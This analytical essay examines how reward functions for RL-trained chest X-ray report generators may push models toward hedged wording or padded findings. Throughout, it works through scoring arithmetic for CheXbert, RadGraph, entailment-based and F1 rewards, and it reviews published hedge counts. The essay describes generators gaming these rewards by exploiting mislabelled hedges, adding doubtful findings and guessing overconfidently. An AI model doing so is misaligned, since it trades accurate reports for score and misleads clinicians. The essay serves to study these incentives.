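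The denial scores higher than the hedge, even though the radiologist saw an effusion. Both keep "left" and "pleural" and get the effusion's label wrong, but the hedge also gets the label for "small" wrong, while the denial omits that word. RadGraph rewards give no more credit for labeling a present finding "uncertain" than for labeling it "absent".

These scores are for a single phrase. The 500 hand-marked reports contain about 29 entities each, so in an otherwise perfect report of that length, hedging the small effusion would lower the score from 1 to about 0.93. That drop is still enough to matter in training, which depends on differences in score between reports on the same image.

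### When RadGraph favors a hedge

To see what a generator should write when it is unsure, suppose the reference mentions a left pleural effusion in some form, and the generator must choose between asserting, hedging and denying it. With the three entities "left", "pleural" and "effusion", the right label scores 1 and either wrong label scores 0.67. The average score for each wording is therefore

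0.67 + 0.33 × (the probability that the reference uses that label).

A hedge scores best here only if "uncertain" is the most likely of the three labels. If the radiologist will certainly either assert or deny the effusion, a hedge always scores 0.67, less than either firm statement scores on average.

Radiologists in Rabaey and colleagues' sample hedged pneumonia more often than they denied it or asserted it firmly, so a generator with no information beyond the reference's mention of pneumonia would score best by hedging every time. This reward favors the most common wording, as does a CheXbert reward that keeps "uncertain" as its own class. The reward would discourage hedging on effusions, which the same radiologists seldom hedged.

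### Hedges that RadGraph misreads

RadGraph is less reliable on uncertain observations than on the others. On 50 MIMIC-CXR test reports, Jain and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.70 for uncertain observations, 0.92 for present ones and 0.95 for absent ones. Radiologists scored 0.95 against each other on the uncertain label in the same reports. RadGraph's 0.70 is a rough estimate because the reports contain only about 43 uncertain observations. On Stanford reports, RadGraph scored 0.71 on this label and the radiologists only 0.76, which suggests that some hedges are ambiguous to people as well.

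Some of the disagreements were over mild hedges. A radiologist marked osteopenia (low bone density) as present in "with suggestion of osteopenia", while the network marked it uncertain. The opposite error, labeling a hedged finding as present, matters more for drift toward hedged wording. The hedge then gets full credit when the reference states the finding firmly, and a generator could learn to prefer the phrases that RadGraph mislabels.

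RadGraph can also record doubt as a relation instead of a label. In an example from Delbrouck and colleagues, an opacity is "suggestive of" an infection, but the infection itself is labelled present. A report that asserted the infection outright would match that item under all three versions of the reward, so RadGraph rewards barely distinguish this kind of hedge from a firm statement.

### An entailment reward built on entities

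RadGraph marks uncertainty word by word. The reward in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also compares whole sentences. Miura and colleagues started with a simpler score, the F1 between the disease and anatomy terms in the generated and reference reports. That score ignores whether a finding is present, possible or absent, so "effusion", "possible effusion" and "no effusion" all get credit for the word "effusion". Training on it could lead a generator to report too much disease, so they added a check for contradictions.

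The check is an entailment model, also called a natural language inference model, whose verdict can be entailment, contradiction or neutral. For precision, the reward goes through the entities in the generated report:

1. It takes the generated sentence that contains the entity.
2. It finds the most similar sentence in the reference, using BERTScore, a measure that compares words by their meaning in context.
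3. It asks the inference model whether the reference sentence entails or contradicts the generated one.
4. It gives the entity credit or not, according to the table below.

| Verdict | Entity also in the reference | Entity not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Credit | Credit |
| Neutral | Credit | No credit |
| Contradiction | No credit | No credit |

For recall, the reward repeats the steps with the two reports swapped. It then combines precision and recall as an F1.

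An entity that appears in both reports gets credit unless the verdict is a contradiction, so a neutral verdict doesn't lower the score. In the paper's example, a generated report describes a left-sided pleural effusion that has grown, while the reference says there is no left pleural effusion. The two sentences contradict each other, so "pleural" and "effusion" get no credit.

A hedge may avoid being judged a contradiction. "A small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded" is compatible with a report that found no effusion, since a small one can be invisible on an X-ray. The table below gives the scores if the inference model judges a hedge neutral against both a firm assertion and a denial. It uses the same entities as the RadGraph example and assumes that the reward pairs the right sentences.

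| Generated sentence | Reference: "small left pleural effusion" | Reference: "no left pleural effusion" |
|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion" | 1 | 0 |
| "Possible small left pleural effusion" | 1 | 0.86 |
| "No left pleural effusion" | 0 | 1 |

The hedge scores as much as the firm statement when the radiologist saw an effusion, and loses only the credit for "small" when the radiologist did not. If *p* is the probability that the reference asserts the effusion, the firm statement averages *p*, the denial averages 1 − *p*, and the hedge averages 0.86 + 0.14*p*. The hedge beats the firm statement at every probability below 1, and beats the denial whenever *p* is above 1/8. Training on this reward would encourage a generator to hedge even a large, obvious effusion, since the hedge scores the same as the firm statement when the radiologist agrees and higher in the rare case when the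 radiologist disagrees.

### Does the inference model judge hedges neutral?

The way Miura and colleagues trained their inference model makes this less certain. An existing medical model did poorly on radiology sentences, so they used automatic rules to create 6,000 extra training pairs from MIMIC-CXR reports. The rules treat a sentence as negated if it contains a negation or an expression of uncertainty. In the paper's introduction, they likewise give a lesion "not excluded" as an example of a negation.

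The rule for contradictions pairs a negated sentence with one that mentions the same entities. Because a hedged sentence counts as negated, "possible pleural effusion" and "there is a pleural effusion" can become a training example of a contradiction. The rule for entailment requires two similar sentences that are both negated or both not negated, so "possible pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" can become an example of entailment.

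A model that learned these rules perfectly would treat a hedge as a denial. The hedge in the table would then score 0 against the firm assertion and 1 against the denial, the same as "no left pleural effusion". This would create an incentive similar to that of a CheXbert reward that counts uncertain labels as negative. Generators would lose credit by hedging findings that radiologists assert, but could replace "no effusion" with "possible effusion" without losing any.

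Under either assumption, hedging avoids the contradiction that a firm statement would produce when the radiologist denies the finding. The assumptions differ on whether a hedged statement still earns credit when the radiologist asserts the finding, and the overall incentive to hedge depends on that.

The published results don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The extra pairs raised the model's accuracy on 480 expert-labelled radiology test pairs from 53% to 78%. But they made up less than a third of its 19,000 training pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many contained hedges or how accurate the model was on those. The model could also classify "possible effusion" as contradicting "no effusion", in which case a hedge would be no safer than a firm statement. The team released its code, so anyone could test the model on a few hundred pairs that differ only in a hedge.

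A neutral label can also leave errors unrelated to hedging unpenalized. One training rule labels a left effusion paired with a right effusion as neutral, so a generator that puts the effusion on the wrong side may keep the credit for "pleural" and "effusion". Still, the contradiction check appears to have some effect. When Miura and colleagues added it to the simpler score, precision on five common findings rose from 46% to 50% and recall fell from 73% to 65%. They measured both with CheXbert labels, which do not show whether the remaining false findings were hedged.

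### OraPO's fact reward

The entailment reward in *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares individual claims in the generated report with a list of findings that an automatic labeller extracted from the reference, rather than with the reference text itself.

First, the language model GPT-4.1 splits the generated report into short factual claims, such as "no pleural effusion" or "linear atelectasis at the left base". A language model then checks whether any claim entails each of the 14 CheXpert findings. If one does, the report counts as positive for that finding. A claim that explicitly contradicts a finding counts as a false positive for it. The reward is an F-score of the resulting precision and recall, with a parameter β that can give recall more weight.

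The reference labels are only 1 or 0, and the method has no stated rule for uncertain claims. GPT-4.1 could drop the hedge from "possible pneumonia" when it extracts the claims, or keep it, in which case the hedged claim could pass or fail the entailment check. A hedged claim that passes receives the same reward as a firm statement, and one that fails receives the same reward as leaving the finding out.

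One of the paper's examples suggests that the reward counts uncertain findings as positive in both the reference and the generated report. The radiologist wrote that an opacity "could represent pneumonia", and the reference labels list pneumonia as positive. The generated report described a patchy opacity and never mentioned pneumonia. The checker still credited it with pneumonia, on the grounds that such an opacity could represent pneumonia. Since the checker accepted a possibility that it inferred itself, it would presumably also accept one stated in the generated report. This is a single case that the team chose to display.

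Such a reward doesn't favor hedged wording over firm wording, but extra weight on recall would favor mentioning doubtful findings. Suppose a report has two correct findings and no errors, and the generator must decide whether to add a third. With β = 1, adding it raises the average score if it is more than 50% likely to be in the reference. With β = 2, an illustrative value at which a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the formula, the threshold falls to 24%. Some of the added findings might be hedged, which would raise the overall hedge rate through the composition effect.

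The trained model mentioned findings freely. Chen and colleagues report a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.24 for OraPO on Stanford reports, and say the emphasis on recall was deliberate. These scores don't measure whether the extra findings were hedged. OraPO skips supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its generator doesn't start with the hedging habits it would have learned from radiologists' reports. It could still pick some up from a second training signal, which teaches it to prefer the radiologist's report to its own failed attempts.

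### Comparing the rewards

The table compares a hedge with a firm assertion of the same finding. The CheXbert row uses RadEval's default collapse rule.

| Reward | Radiologist asserts the finding | Radiologist denies the finding |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert, uncertain as positive | Hedge scores the same | Hedge scores the same |
| RadGraph | Hedge loses the observation, keeps the anatomy | Hedge scores the same |
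| Miura and colleagues, hedge judged neutral | Hedge scores the same | Hedge keeps credit that the firm statement loses |
| Miura and colleagues, hedge judged a denial | Hedge loses all credit | Hedge keeps credit that the firm statement loses |
| OraPO, hedge accepted as the finding | Hedge scores the same | Hedge scores the same |

Of the three families, only RadGraph by design penalizes a hedged finding when the reference states it firmly. CheXbert rewards and OraPO's reward do not penalize the hedge if they count uncertain findings as positive. The entailment reward is the only one in the table that could make hedging the safest choice for a finding that radiologists usually state firmly, and only if its inference model classifies hedged findings as neutral.

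Many developers combine several scores, so a single score can decide between hedged and firm wording when the others don't favor either. In Huang and colleagues' reward for ARIVE, for example, the CheXbert scores probably don't favor either wording. The RadGraph score would then favor whichever wording radiologists usually use in a given situation.

The effect of a hedge on RadCliQ, the reward that Gundersen and colleagues used, is harder to predict. RadCliQ is a fixed weighted sum of four standardized scores: RadGraph F1, the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert vectors, BERTScore, and BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The RadGraph score penalizes a hedge when the reference is firm, and the two text scores usually will too, slightly, because the hedging word is not in the reference. These scores favor a hedge when the reference is also hedged. RadCliQ therefore gives some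 protection against hedges that radiologists would not have written.

The CheXbert vectors could weaken that protection when the finding is uncertain. Vector similarity gives partial credit for near matches, and a hedge may be fairly close to both an assertion and a denial. Suppose similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the vectors for "effusion" and "no effusion" are 60 degrees apart, and the vector for "possible effusion" lies exactly halfway between them. The hedge then scores 0.87 whether the radiologist wrote "effusion" or "no effusion". A firm statement scores 1 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, so it averages 0.75 when both are equally likely. The hedge has the highest average score whenever the probability of an effusion is between about 0.27 and 0.73.

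These angles are invented, and nothing in CheXbert's training requires hedges to lie halfway between assertions and denials. In a full report, one finding would also move the vector much less. But the calculation shows that RadCliQ could reward hedging even though it has no collapse rule. BERTScore also compares vectors, so it could have the same effect. Whether RadCliQ as a whole favors the hedge would depend on how these effects compare with the RadGraph penalty, which a developer could check before training by scoring the three wordings against real reference reports.

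## The argument for drift, premise by premise

A reward that favors hedges doesn't by itself change how a model writes. The argument that training turns such a reward into hedging drift rests on four premises:

1. A hedged mention of a finding earns credit when the radiologist reported the finding.
2. When the radiologist did not report it, a hedged mention costs less than a firm one.
3. The model already hedges some of the time, so training can find hedged wording and reinforce it.
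4. Nothing else in training pushes the wording back.

Premise 2 is the weakest because it is false for CheXbert rewards that count uncertain findings as positive. Those rewards could still raise the overall hedge rate by training the model to mention more doubtful findings.

### Credit for a hedged mention

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the collapse rule, which differs between teams. RadEval's default gives a hedged finding full credit. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) counts uncertain labels as negative when testing its chest X-ray generator, so a hedged finding gets no credit on its CheXpert score.

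The premise is only that hedged wording receives credit, so the objection that the credit is deserved doesn't refute it. The objection is a good reason to keep the credit, because "possible pneumonia" is more useful than silence when the patient has pneumonia, and a reward that gave it no credit would train the model to leave out doubtful findings.

The argument would also work with a weaker premise. If the scoring program ignores uncertain labels, a hedge earns no credit, but it can still be the best choice because training responds to the average reward for each wording.

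### When a hedge and a firm mention tie

Suppose GRPO samples four reports for an image on which the radiologist saw a left pleural effusion. The reports differ only in their statements about the effusion, and the reward counts uncertain findings as positive. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

| What the report contains | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible left pleural effusion" | 0.6 | +1 |
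| "Left pleural effusion" | 0.6 | +1 |
| No mention of an effusion | 0.4 | −1 |
| No mention of an effusion | 0.4 | −1 |

Training reinforces the hedged and firm mentions equally and discourages the omissions. The model learns to mention the effusion, but the reward doesn't favor either wording. If the radiologist had seen no effusion, both mentions would have scored below the omissions by the same amount.

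Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a general rule for a model that chooses between two kinds of answer. On average, a group of *n* samples pushes the model toward one of them with a strength proportional to

(*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × (the difference between their average rewards),

where *h* is the model's current probability of giving that answer. If a hedge and a firm statement always receive the same reward, the difference is zero and so is the average push.

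The derivation leaves out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. This doesn't affect a tie, but it matters when one answer earns a fixed reward and the other earns a reward only some of the time. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, the risky answer succeeds 77% of the time, so its reward for success must be about 1.3 times the fixed reward to break even. They calculate that with the division, the two rewards would only need to be equal. Break-even probabilities based on average rewards are therefore approximate for standard GRPO, which may favor firm statements somewhat more when the model is usually right.

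A tie removes the systematic push, but the hedged share can still change by chance. In the table, half of the mentions are hedged. If the model normally hedges 30% of its effusion mentions, this group happens to contain more hedging than usual, and the update slightly raises the hedged share. Groups with only firm mentions lower it. These effects cancel on average but may not within a single training run, so a small rise in hedging in one run could be due to chance.

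A defender of the argument could reply that another term in the reward may break the tie. The argument would then depend on those other terms, many of which give higher scores to whatever wording radiologists use most.

### What the model already samples

Premise 3 has better support. SFT teaches a model to reproduce radiologists' hedges, so hedged sentences appear in its samples without special exploration. Their frequency affects the strength of the push in Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, which is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*). That factor is largest when the model uses hedged and unhedged wording about equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always uses one.

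The next table applies the rule to the hedge rates in Rabaey and colleagues' sample. It assumes that the model hedges each finding as often as the radiologists in that sample did, that this rate is the same for every image, and that all eight reports in a group mention the finding.

| Finding | Hedge rate | *h*(1 − *h*) | Groups of eight containing both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 46% | 0.25 | 99% |
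| Atelectasis | 38% | 0.24 | 98% |
| Pleural effusion | 27% | 0.20 | 92% |
| Pneumothorax | 20% | 0.16 | 83% |
| Pneumonia | 87% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2% | 0.02 | 15% |

For the same difference in reward, the push on atelectasis would be about twelve times the push on cardiomegaly. Any effect of the reward on hedging should therefore show up first in consolidation, atelectasis and effusion. Hedging can increase less for pneumonia, because radiologists already hedge most of the pneumonias they report.

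A model trained on radiologists' reports will often hedge a faint opacity but almost never a large, obvious effusion. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes that hedge rates are the same on every image. If they differ, GRPO would mainly reinforce hedges where the evidence is weak, and this would cause drift only if the hedging spread to obvious findings.

Hedged wording could spread because training on one image also changes what the model writes about others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in small language models. In one task, the model judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems where the conclusion followed shifted the model's verdict on problems where it didn't follow about as much as an update on that second group did. In another task, a model judged whether short programs contained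 bugs. After 30 steps of training only on buggy programs, it called none of the held-out correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. That was a single run, but it shows how far a rewarded answer can spread when the training data has no examples that call for a different answer.

In report generation, images with obvious findings could push the model back toward firm wording if the reward ignores uncertain labels, because a firm "large effusion" then earns credit that a hedge doesn't. Miura and colleagues' entailment reward offers no such protection if its inference model labels hedges neutral.

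Spillover may also be much weaker for hedges than it was in these experiments. The models in those experiments began each answer with one of two verdicts, whereas a report generator uses "possible" mid-report, depending on the image and the preceding words. Measuring how a training update on faint opacities changes the wording for large effusions would settle this, and requires only the model's gradients.

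Noise is another obstacle. Guo and colleagues found that CheXpert F1 varied widely among reports sampled for the same image, and that training on it consistently collapsed early. Larger score differences unrelated to hedging could mask a small advantage for hedged wording.

### What pushes back

Premise 4 is false as stated, since most training setups include a KL penalty and many include a text-overlap score. Whether these prevent drift toward hedged wording depends on how strong they are and in which direction they push.

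The KL penalty works well against random changes but poorly against a steady incentive. Suppose the model starts with probability *h*₀ of hedging a finding, and hedged reports have an average advantage that is Δ higher than firm ones. With a KL multiplier β, the model does best by choosing the *h* that maximizes *h*Δ minus β times the divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = log(*h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)) + Δ/β.

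If Δ is zero, the optimal hedge rate is the original one. If Δ is 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, and the model starts at a hedge rate of 30%, Guo and colleagues' base multiplier of 0.10 gives an optimum of 54%. The multiplier of 0.04 used for UR2-MLLM gives 84%, and Gundersen and colleagues' 0.01 gives almost 100%. Real training may stop long before it reaches these optima, and Δ would change along the way. Still, the calculation suggests that the usual penalties would not prevent drift if hedges consistently earned more reward.

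Developers can't simply leave the penalty out. When Guo and colleagues did so, the rewards of the sampled reports fell toward zero early in training. Their full method keeps the penalty but weakens it over long runs. Every three epochs, it replaces the reference version of the model with the best checkpoint so far, judged mostly by text overlap with radiologists' reports. The penalty then starts again from zero, so it no longer limits any hedging the model has already learned.

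Text-overlap scores depend directly on wording. BLEU-4, Guo and colleagues' only reward, measures how many of the generated report's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference. If a ten-word sentence matches the reference exactly, adding "possible" at the front lowers its score from 1 to 0.89. If the reference begins with "possible" and the model leaves it out, the score falls to 0.90, because BLEU penalizes text that is shorter than the reference. Since the two errors lower the score by nearly the same amount, the model scores best with whichever wording the radiologist is more likely to have used. In a whole report, one hedge would change the score much less.

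Most reference statements are firm, but they can discourage hedging only if the reward distinguishes them from hedged ones. A CheXbert reward that counts uncertain as positive does not make this distinction. Pneumonia is an exception because most reference statements about it are hedged, so BLEU or RadGraph rewards would push the model toward hedging on that finding.

Premise 4 therefore comes closest to being true when the reward has no text-overlap or RadGraph term and the KL multiplier is small.

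### An indirect route through doubtful findings

The indirect route depends on how probable a finding must be before mentioning it raises F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by predicting a label whenever its probability is at least half the best achievable F1.

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of findings the generated reports mention plus the number the references mention. One more mention adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator, 2TP, if it is right. If the probability of being right is *p*, the numerator grows by 2*p* on average, so the mention raises the expected score when *p* is greater than half the current F1.

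Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. It is 0.25 for an F1 of 0.5, which is realistic for report generators. The highest CheXpert F1 in Guo and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-CXR was 0.506. A generator at that level would maximize its score by mentioning findings that are up to about three times as likely to be absent from the reference as present.

The result applies to F1 over a whole dataset. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves a related result, that a single probability threshold is optimal in that setting. Reinforcement learning usually scores one report at a time, so the threshold depends on the rest of the report. Suppose a report has one hit and two errors, for an F1 of 0.5, and the model can either add or omit a doubtful finding.

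- Mentioning it gives 0.67 if the reference contains it and 0.40 if not.
- Omitting it gives 0.40 if the reference contains it and 0.50 if not.

Mentioning the finding scores higher on average when its probability is above 0.27, which is close to the dataset threshold. If the rest of the report is perfect, the threshold rises to 0.5. If the report has no correct findings yet and has already missed one, mentioning the finding scores higher on average at any probability above zero.

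Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier that can't distinguish between cases at all maximizes dataset F1 by predicting the label every time, however rare it is. This extreme result doesn't carry over to a per-report reward, which wouldn't encourage a generator to mention in every report a finding that has a 5% chance of being present, because 5% is usually well below the threshold for mentioning it in a given report.

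The threshold also determines whether reward training makes mentions of a finding more or less frequent. After SFT, a model might mention a finding in 40% of the reports it samples for an image, because radiologists mention it for 40% of similar images. With a threshold of 0.27, reward training would push that share toward 100%, but it would eliminate mentions of a finding that appears in only 20% of the sampled reports. The total number of doubtful mentions rises only if the increases outweigh the decreases.

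If training leads the model to mention more doubtful findings, hedging is likely to increase, because a model that learned from radiologists' prose tends to hedge such findings. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 non-negated mentions, 10 of them hedged. Training adds 40 mentions of doubtful findings, and the model hedges 20 of them. The hedge rate rises from 10% to 30/140, or 21%. This rise is a composition effect rather than hedging drift, because the model still words the original 100 mentions exactly as before.

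This route is an inference from the F1 formula and from the way SFT trains the model to copy radiologists' wording. It requires the reward to count uncertain findings as positive, so that a hedged mention can earn the extra credit. The numbers in the example are invented.

Language models sometimes learn to say more when a reward adds up credit for separate points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a clinical-consultation model whose answers became four times as long after training on a checklist of criteria. Two other language models compared the answers without seeing the checklist, and both preferred those from the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing tasks. The comparison also didn't count hedges. F1 penalizes wrong additions directly, so a report generator has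 less to gain from padding.

### The case for the opposite outcome

Research on language models in general gives a reason to expect reward training to reduce hedging. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way, and they argue that training models to do well on such benchmarks encourages confident guessing.

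Results from reward training fit this prediction. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require information from several passages. They rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. They also asked the model to state its confidence in each answer and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

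| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, before | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Training task, after | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Other tasks, before | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Other tasks, after | 53.9% | 0.46 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on the training task comes from higher accuracy. If a model's stated confidence were 100% on every answer, its calibration error would equal its error rate, which after training was 0.37 on the training task and 0.46 on the others. Both match the measured calibration errors, so the trained model's stated confidence must have been almost 100% nearly everywhere. By the same arithmetic, its average stated confidence before training was about 93%, if it was overconfident throughout.

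*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards are worse at abstaining than their base versions, even when they express uncertainty in their reasoning. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence in both pretrained and reward-trained models, so some of it is present before reward training.

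The outcome reverses when the reward gives credit for expressing uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the model full credit for either answering correctly or saying that it is uncertain. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterward it abstained on 55.2% of questions in a test of factual knowledge and 27.5% in a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on the factual test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on the science test, so it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Abstaining every time would have earned full credit, but the model stopped well short of that, which suggests that the behavior a reward scores highest does not reliably predict how far training will go.

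Developers can also adjust the size of the effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Stronger incentives can produce a result much closer to drift. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on grade-school math, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before this training, about 70% of the model's answers were correct. With a penalty of about 3 points, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it was answering no more than 3% of held-out problems by the end of both runs. A penalty of 9 justifies answering only when the chance of being right is above 90%, but many grade-school problems should be easy enough to meet that threshold,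 so the model had apparently learned to abstain on easy problems as well as hard ones.

These experiments had different results because their rewards treat uncertainty differently. Label-based rewards also differ in this way. If uncertain counts as positive, "possible pneumonia" is scored as a guess that pneumonia is present, so Kalai and colleagues' argument gives no reason for the model to drop the hedge. If uncertain labels are ignored, hedging is like answering "I don't know" on a test that allows it. If uncertain counts as negative, a hedge earns nothing, as on a right-or-wrong test, and training may favor a confident guess.

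F1 penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer to discourage answers with a confidence below *t*. By that formula, the F1 threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a penalty of one-third of a point. If uncertain labels count as negative, a generator with an F1 of 0.5 would do best to state an effusion firmly whenever the chance that the reference firmly states one is above about 25%. Pneumonia would seldom reach that threshold, because radiologists so rarely state it firmly.

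None of these experiments measured hedges inside a longer text. Unlike "I don't know", which replaces the answer, a hedge such as "possible pneumonia" still names the disease. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as another way to signal uncertainty but leave it out of their formal analysis.

A report generator could become more confident while hedging more. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which learns hedged phrases from reports is reproducing the radiologists' confidence, not expressing its own. They asked MedGemma, a medical model, to rate its confidence in each chest X-ray report it wrote, before they had trained it further. Its calibration error was 0.64, and its reports averaged 0.26 on an automatic quality score that runs from 0 to 1. If it was overconfident throughout, its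 average stated confidence was about 0.90. If such a model began writing "possible" and "may represent" more often, that would not show that it had become less sure of its reports.

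## Hedge counts before and after reinforcement learning

Only one published study appears to count hedges in the same report generator before and after reward training. In the UR2-MLLM paper, Chen and colleagues found that the rates of "appears" and "suggestive of" roughly doubled during reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that a label-based reward increases hedging, because the training also taught the model to look again at doubtful parts of the image and to hedge whenever it did so, and rewarded it for looking again.

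### How the model learned to hedge

UR2-MLLM starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters that takes images and text as input. Before reinforcement learning, it goes through two stages of supervised fine-tuning that both emphasize uncertainty.

In Stage 1, the model learns to list only the regions of a chest X-ray that the radiologist was uncertain about, with box coordinates and the uncertain phrase from the report for each. The training set has 101,457 images and 542,834 boxes. The number of boxes is more than three times the number of hedges that Chen and colleagues counted in all of MIMIC-CXR. This may be partly because one hedged sentence can belong to several boxes, but the language model that selected the phrases may also have marked some firm statements as uncertain.

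Stage 2 teaches the model to write findings, a passage of reasoning and an impression. Its 1,909 examples build on reasoning text from an earlier system called CURV. In 1,292 of them, Chen and colleagues inserted "revisits", places in the reasoning where the model names a region, gives its coordinates and points to the matching image patches. A language model rewrote the sentence before each revisit and wrote a short summary to follow it. Both had to contain a hedge from a fixed list of 12, which includes "appears", "suggestive of" and "possible". If the language model failed twice, a simple program inserted "may".

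The 1,292 examples contain 3,172 revisits, so each example has about five required hedges on average, while the average MIMIC-CXR report has 0.56. The summary needed a hedge even when the language model was instructed to confirm the finding. UR2-MLLM therefore learned from the examples to hedge regardless of what the second look showed.

Stage 3 is GRPO with four rewards:

- The format reward checks that the three sections are present and in order.
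- The accuracy reward measures agreement with the reference on the 14 CheXpert labels.
- The coherence reward measures whether the reasoning is consistent with the findings and impression.
- The grounding reward scores the revisits.

Only the accuracy reward is label-based. Chen and colleagues don't state its collapse rule or how much weight each reward has.

The paper describes the grounding reward in two ways. In the main text, it is the similarity between the image region inside the box and the summary sentence, minus the average similarity for random boxes of the same size. An output with no revisits gets zero. In the appendix, the reward instead depends on whether the boxes line up with regions marked as uncertain in Stage 1. Under either description, the model can earn this reward only by revisiting. Because GRPO reinforces whole outputs, rewarding revisits also reinforces the hedges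 around them.

### The counts

Chen and colleagues counted hedges in the outputs for 200 test images and in the radiologists' reports on the same images. The table gives the rates per thousand words.

| Text | "appears" | "suggestive of" | "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 2.03 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Model after SFT | 4.34 | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| Model after GRPO, all four rewards | 8.11 | 4.74 | Not stated in the text |
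| Model after GRPO, no grounding reward | 6.65 | 2.77 | 2.37 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT established the overuse of these hedges and GRPO accentuated it. The overuse did begin with SFT, but "accentuated" understates GRPO's contribution. For both "appears" and "suggestive of", about 60% of the final model's excess over the radiologists arose during GRPO.

The run without the grounding reward comes closest to testing the label-based reward. In that run, all three hedges were still more common than after SFT. The increase in "appears" was about 61% as large as with all four rewards, and the increase in "suggestive of" was about 23% as large. The grounding reward therefore can't fully explain the increases. But the format and coherence rewards were still active in this run, and no run removed the accuracy reward. The coherence reward could plausibly have contributed, because a report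 that matches heavily hedged reasoning may take over some of its hedges. Further training could also have changed the wording regardless of which rewards were used.

Comparing only these three terms exaggerates the grounding reward's effect on hedging overall. The model trained without that reward used several other hedges more often than the full-reward model did. It used "could" 1.51 times per thousand words, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists, and "possibly" 1.26 times, compared with 0.33.

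Some of the increase might come from the model replacing one hedge with another. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how reporting style affects the evaluation of chest X-ray reports, treats "consistent with atelectasis" and "likely represents atelectasis" as expressing about the same uncertainty. From SFT to full-reward GRPO, "appears" and "suggestive of" together rose by 6.3 per thousand words. The radiologists used "likely", "may", "consistent with" and "could" at a combined rate of 6.35 per thousand. If the SFT model used those four at the radiologists' rates, nearly all of them would have had to disappear to offset the rise. Total hedging therefore probably increased, unless the SFT model used other hedges much more than radiologists do.

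The counting method may also inflate the gap between the model and the radiologists. Chen and colleagues counted only exact matches with a fixed vocabulary, and their rewriting instructions had banned inflected forms such as "suggesting". If the vocabulary lacks that form, a radiologist's "suggesting pneumonia" would not be counted, whereas the model had learned to use the listed forms. This problem affects the comparison with radiologists much more than the one between SFT and GRPO.

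"Cannot exclude" is not among the terms whose growth Chen and colleagues describe, or on the list of 12 terms for the Stage 2 examples. "Suggestive of pneumonia" favors a diagnosis of pneumonia, and "appears" is often a habit of style. On this evidence, the model was not learning to avoid errors by using phrases that barely indicate whether a finding is present. Still, "appears" doesn't account for the whole increase, since "suggestive of" more than doubled.

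### Does the count include the reasoning?

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they counted hedges in the whole output or only in the findings and impression. The difference matters because the required hedges in the Stage 2 examples are in the reasoning, and a clinician might read only the report.

Each published rate is a whole number of hedges divided by the number of words, so only certain text lengths can produce a given set of rates. Chen and colleagues' nine rates for the radiologists fit a text of about 12,290 words, or 61 words per report. At that length, the radiologists would have written "appears" 25 times, "suggestive of" six times and "possible" five times. Their six rates for the model without the grounding reward don't fit any text shorter than about 32,500 words, or 162 words per output.

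This calculation assumes correctly rounded rates and one output per image. If both assumptions hold, either the model writes reports more than two and a half times as long as the radiologists', or the count includes the model's reasoning. The second explanation seems more likely.

In one of the paper's examples, the displayed part of the generated report states mild cardiomegaly and mild pulmonary congestion without a hedge, while the reasoning for the same image contains "may indicate", "suggests possible" and "appears to be consistent with". The reasoning also discusses a possible tumor that is absent from the displayed report text. Chen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate success, so it may not be typical.

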